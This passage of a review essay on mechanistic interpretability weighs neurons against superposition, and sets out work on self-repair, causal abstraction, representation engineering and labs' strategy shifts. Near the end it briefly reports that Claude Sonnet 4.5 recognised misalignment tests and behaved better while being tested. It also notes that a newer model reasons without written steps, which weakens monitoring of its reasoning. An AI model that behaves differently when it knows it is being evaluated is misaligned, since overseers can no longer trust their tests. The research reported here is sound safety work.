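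Work from outside Goodfire also supports using neurons as units. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so its output can be simpler than the list of texts that activate it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it adds a vector for "John" in both cases.

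In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure relies on the J-lens, a method for reading out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noisy gradients distort the J-lens and offer an improved version.

With facts, however, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got one wrong, though those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact. Knowledge can therefore be distributed, in the sense that many units contribute to the same answer, even when each unit is readable. A companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did,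 but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Were the founding examples misread?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, makes the most sweeping case for neurons. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and co-wrote the study of Qwen's neurons, calls the essay a working hypothesis. Cammarata also helped produce some of the original evidence for superposition, and now thinks it was a mistake.

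That evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. One of its neurons became famous for responding to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now says that the neuron detects V shapes, according to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces, flames and jets of water, and round shapes push its activation the other way. Researchers had studied such neurons by generating the image that activated them most. Because the training data contained so many animals, these images contained whiskers and fur, which made the neuron look like an animal detector.

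The other example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah had thought the network was storing "car" in a combination of unrelated neurons for later layers to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. According to 高, the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera, which is useful for recognising both dogs and cars. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit like this.

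Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" as an alternative to superposition, in which a neuron develops new functions during training that branch off from its earlier ones. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles". About 90% of poles had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

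These percentages depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata admits. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several current tests, including whether a neuron fires on a coherent set of inputs, whether it has a short description and whether it plays a single causal role. A neuron can pass one test and fail another. The "do it yourself" neuron has an understandable history, but a researcher who saw only its activating texts might reasonably call it polysemantic. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

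Vision models provide contrary evidence too. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image network even older than InceptionV1, neurons gave less complete and less interpretable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Cammarata could reply that the problem is old architectures, because 99–100% of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer became easy to interpret after some standard improvements to its design. But that result may be better evidence about modern networks than about whether the old ones used superposition.

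Cammarata also tried to force superposition to appear. According to 高, he cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The 10 neurons were still interpretable but covered broader categories. For instance, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. If networks combine unrelated features when they have too few neurons, these 10 should have responded to mixtures of unrelated features.

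In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) got a very different result from compression. They trained a five-layer language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. When they trained a dense MLP to imitate one of these sparse MLPs, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the original neurons.

The two experiments may be compatible. Cammarata's network could learn coarser categories, while the dense MLP had to reproduce a computation that already contained fine distinctions. Which network is closer to an ordinary language model probably depends on how many fine distinctions the language model's training rewards, and neither experiment measures that.

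The residual stream could contain superposition even if Cammarata is right about neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer has 14,336 neurons that write into a stream of 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors cannot all be perpendicular. If most of those neurons represent different features, some of those features must overlap in the stream.

The sparse model is useful in its own right because its neurons are a known answer to the question of which units to use. In an automated test of how well short descriptions predict when a neuron fires, its neurons scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for those of a dense model with the same loss and 0.5 for guessing. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons recovered 95% of the model's probability for "eat", and ablating them left about 20% of it. In 14 of 15 further examples, circuits of at most 50 neurons, with a median of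 12, were equally faithful. This shows that training can produce a language model with small, readable circuits, but the researchers imposed the sparsity, so it isn't evidence that ordinary models contain such circuits.

Because the correct units were known, Korznikov and colleagues could also test the learned dictionaries directly. They compared the vector that each neuron writes with the closest feature in an SAE of the right size. The average similarity was 0.465 for the SAE and 0.709 for a transcoder, where 1 is a perfect match. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss the units that produced them.

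### Splitting weights, or looking for variables

Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun, Lee Sharkey and colleagues look for units in the weights instead of the activations, an approach they call parameter decomposition. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. They then train the pieces so that, on any given input, ablating most of them doesn't change the output. Pieces that work together form a mechanism, which may span many neurons. Because the pieces must add up to the original weights, the method has less room than an SAE to produce structure that the model doesn't use.

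The method still involves choices, such as how to group the pieces. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, grouping pieces that matter on the same inputs worked better than using a measure based on their effects on the output, which Mayner had predicted would work best. The language model in that experiment had only 67 million parameters, so the method cannot yet settle arguments about large models.

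In an approach called causal abstraction, Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts and colleagues start with a hypothesis about the algorithm a model uses. For subject-verb agreement, the hypothesis might include a variable for whether the subject is plural. They search for a subspace of the activations that plays the role of this variable, then swap its contents between runs with singular and plural subjects. If the verb changes as the algorithm predicts and other things stay the same, they have evidence that the model computes with that variable. In the earlier two-neuron example, this search could find the direction (1,1) for "plural".

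The search finds only variables that someone has thought to propose, and a flexible enough search could make almost any hypothesis fit. Success is therefore stronger evidence when the subspace is small and the swaps work on new inputs. With those safeguards, causal abstraction can identify a variable with a precise causal role even when no neuron, head or block is dedicated to it.

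## Redundancy, self-repair and the case for top-down explanation

Work on the name circuit of GPT-2 small gave early evidence against the claim that removing a circuit removes the behaviour. When Wang and colleagues ablated the three name movers, the heads that copy "Mary" to the output, the model's preference for "Mary" hardly fell, because other heads, called backup name movers, began copying the name instead. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups were a product of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units so that a network can't rely too much on any one of them. If so, backups might occur only in models trained with dropout.

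### The hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model from the Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when researchers ablate the layer and let later layers react. They ablated a layer by replacing its output with outputs it produced on 15 other prompts.

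For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers. When attention layer 18 was ablated, for example, attention layer 20 added much more to the top answer's logit than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP layers, which often lower that logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the drop in the logit.

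The two reactions mean different things, as a toy model from the same paper makes clear. Let $u$ be the input, $x$ an early part that normally passes $u$ on unchanged, and $f$ the response of a later part:

$$y = x(u) + f(x,u)$$

$$f_{\text{erasure}} = -x, \qquad f_{\text{self-repair}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose $u$ is 3. With erasure, the output is 3 − 3 = 0, and setting $x$ to zero leaves it at 0. With self-repair, the output is 3 + 0 = 3, and after the ablation it is 0 + 3 = 3. The ablation doesn't change the output in either case, but another part compensates for it only with self-repair. With erasure, there was nothing to replace because the early part's contribution never reached the output.

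In real models erasure is partial. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which an early part adds $x$ to a logit and a later part subtracts $0.7x$ in response. Ablating the early part then lowers the logit by only $0.3x$, which looks like 70% repair although no backup exists. The 70% that McGrath and colleagues measured therefore doesn't estimate the model's spare capacity. At layer 23 of 32, where a layer's direct effect best predicted the compensation, nearly all of the compensation came from MLPs that had stopped erasing. According to Rushing and Nanda, McDougall and others (2023) found a similar cause for part of the backup behaviour in the name circuit, where some heads normally suppress a copied name and do so less once the copying head is removed.

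### How well models make up for a missing head

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers on one kind of prompt, while Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text, mostly in the Pythia models but also in GPT-2 and Llama. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the drop in the correct token's logit expected from the head's direct effect, minus the actual drop. If a head adds 0.5 to that logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

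Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the model overcompensated, so ablating a helpful head raised the logit of the right answer. Some heads had large direct effects that hardly predicted what ablating them would do.

Some of the repair doesn't come from heads or MLPs at all. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. A head that supports the right answer tends to point the same way as much of the stream, so ablating it usually makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, $S'$, which amplifies whatever is left. If no later part reacts, the change in the logit is

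$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit was 10, the head contributed 0.5 and $S$ is 2% larger than $S'$. The first term is 0.2 and the second −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. They offer this only as a rough guide, and elsewhere give 30% as a share of the repair instead.

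A few neurons account for much of the rest. Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, and examined the neurons in the last layer. The neuron that helped most compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Such neurons had often been erasing the head's contribution, and they erased less after the ablation. Which neurons helped most varied from token to token. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda also suspect that about 40% of the last layer's neurons change slightly after an ablation, in ways that largely cancel out.

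### Correction without ablation

An ablation puts a model in a state that may never occur in ordinary use, so self-repair could be an artefact of the experiment. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in intact models. They measured the cosine similarity between what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average was about −0.2 in five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2). At that value, if the two layers' contributions are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first.

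That is unlikely to be chance, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would almost never reach even −0.1. Layers further apart showed no opposition. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model's layers. It appeared gradually during training, and in OLMo 7B it was absent 5% of the way through and visible by 21%.

Patrawala and colleagues then changed the strength of one layer's contribution to see how the next layer's output changed. Doubling the contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it could make the next layer add some of what was missing instead, especially in early layers. At least some self-repair may therefore be a side effect of a mechanism that is always running, though they caution that this compensation could have a separate cause.

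The correction is also selective, since the next layer cancelled some of the strongest directions in a layer's contribution almost completely and strengthened others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer adds several candidates and the next removes the wrong ones. For the "202" at the end of "1,808,202", one layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next, with more context, keep only "million". They haven't tested this directly. If it is right, the features of an SAE trained on a single layer will include candidates that the next layer removes, as well as features that persist.

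Layer-by-layer correction can't explain everything that looks like backup, because it is absent from GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers. It is also absent from Microsoft's Phi models.

### Does redundancy count against circuits?

Results like these invite a holistic argument against looking for parts at all:

1. Removing a part of a transformer often leaves the behaviour intact.
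2. If a function were located in a part, removing the part would remove the function.
3. So functions are often not located in parts.

The first premise is only partly true. Repair is usually incomplete, and Rushing and Nanda informally observed that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired at all. Some of the apparent robustness also comes from normalisation or reduced erasure, where no other component takes over the lost function.

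The second premise is false wherever a backup exists. A hospital gets its electricity from the grid, even though a generator keeps the lights on in a power cut. The backup name movers can be identified, just as the generator can. Rushing and Nanda report that these heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text, with nothing ablated, and that they start copying names when researchers feed them the residual stream that the main name movers normally read. They suggest that both kinds of head respond to the same signal that a name needs copying. In their account, the earlier head usually copies the name and the signal goes away, but after an ablation the signal persists and a later head responds to it.

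The holist would do better to assume only that if a function is located in a small group of parts, removing the whole group removes the function. Testing whether a function is located in such a group then requires ablating the backups too. If the behaviour disappears, the function was in a small group, but if new backups keep appearing, the holist has a good case. The evidence so far is mixed. Wang and colleagues included the backups in their 26 heads and still found that the model had other ways to do the task, and the repairing neurons in Pythia-160M changed from prompt to prompt.

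Neuroscientists had a similar dispute a century ago. In 1929 Karl Lashley reported that when he removed parts of rats' cortex, their ability to run mazes depended more on how much he removed than on where. Critics replied that a rat can learn a maze by sight, touch and smell, so a lesion that affects one sense leaves the others. Other lesions have much more specific effects. Damage to one area can leave people able to understand speech but barely able to produce it, while damage to another does roughly the reverse. Opposite deficits like these are better evidence of separate functions than any single deficit.

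The comparison with brains favours researchers who look for separable circuits. A brain can reorganise itself in the weeks after an injury, but a model's weights stay fixed during an ablation, so whatever compensates for the damage must already be in the model. Researchers can also undo an ablation and try again thousands of times.

Lesions can also make a part appear to have a function it doesn't have. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) simulated an old microprocessor and removed its transistors one at a time. Some removals stopped only one video game from running, but no transistor was specifically for running that game. Losing a behaviour after an ablation is therefore weak evidence of what the removed part did, unless one also knows what that part computes.

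### Starting from the top

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue against mechanistic interpretability without relying on ablation. They blame the field's lack of insight on a flawed basic assumption. They regard neural networks as complex systems, like brains or the weather, whose large-scale behaviour arises from a vast number of small interactions. Such a system may have no short description in terms of its parts, so they would start with large-scale patterns and work down.

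This is a reasonable warning about how hard the task is, but a complex system can still have separable parts, as bodies have organs. Experiments are needed to establish whether transformers have anything comparable.

Hendrycks instead favors representation engineering, which Andy Zou, Hendrycks and others introduced in 2023. Researchers give a model pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether they ask for an honest or a dishonest answer. They record the activations across whole layers and find the direction that best separates the two kinds of prompt. They can then project new activations onto this direction to estimate how strongly a concept such as honesty is present, and add or subtract the direction to steer the model.

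The approach can be very useful. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found none, largely because the model recognised the tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness, the model behaved in misaligned ways about 8% of the time. The best direction came from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better.

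Successful steering shows that a direction affects behaviour, but not how the model computes the concept or how later parts use it. A small circuit could still write or read that direction. The model may also counteract steering. Patrawala and colleagues cite work in which researchers had to amplify features to as much as ten times their highest natural value, and suggest that later layers were cancelling weaker interventions.

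Christopher Potts responds to the field's critics in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), written for a meeting of academic and industry researchers. The paper describes rapid technical progress and a growing number of successes, alongside reactions that range from scepticism to dismissal. Potts's causal-abstraction work with Geiger and colleagues suggests a more specific reply to Hendrycks, since it is also top-down but still looks for mechanisms.

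### What laboratories concluded about full decomposition

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Most of their reasons are practical. Newer models show more behaviour that matters for safety, the team wants results within about ten years, and tasks with measurable outcomes make it harder for researchers to fool themselves.

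Other reasons that Nanda, Engels and colleagues give concern how models compute. They list superposition, especially across layers, and self-repair, which they say prevents causal interventions from giving clean information. This is more pessimistic than Rushing and Nanda's view in 2024 that partial self-repair seldom hides an important part from someone looking for a circuit. The two views are compatible, since finding a circuit takes much less precision than explaining a whole network. Nanda, Engels and colleagues do not rule out that the ambitious approach could work with more time and investment.

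*AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, shows how hard it can be to explain even a small network completely. The largest network that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters and finds the position of the second-largest of three numbers. A 432-parameter version that handles ten numbers is still not fully understood, despite considerable effort. Under ARC's standard, an explanation must yield an estimate of the network's accuracy from its weights, without leaving more coincidences unexplained than training would account for.

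ARC made some progress on the larger network, finding that five of its 16 neurons form a readable circuit. This circuit keeps track of the largest number so far and of what the largest would be if certain numbers were left out. Most of the other 11 neurons are more densely connected, and ARC could not match them to a clear algorithm. These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time, so they are poor evidence about the structure of transformers. But they do show that a network can contain a neat circuit and still be hard to explain fully. Cammarata claims that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, but describing what a neuron does is far easier than deriving a network's accuracy.

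Anthropic's interpretability team also used to aim at decomposing models completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explained that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading its written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Another is that the team increasingly has to investigate why models have misbehaved. Both reasons would apply even if transformers consisted entirely of separable circuits. Lindsey also acknowledged that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but the cause could as easily be the size of the models or the limits of current tools as distributed computation.
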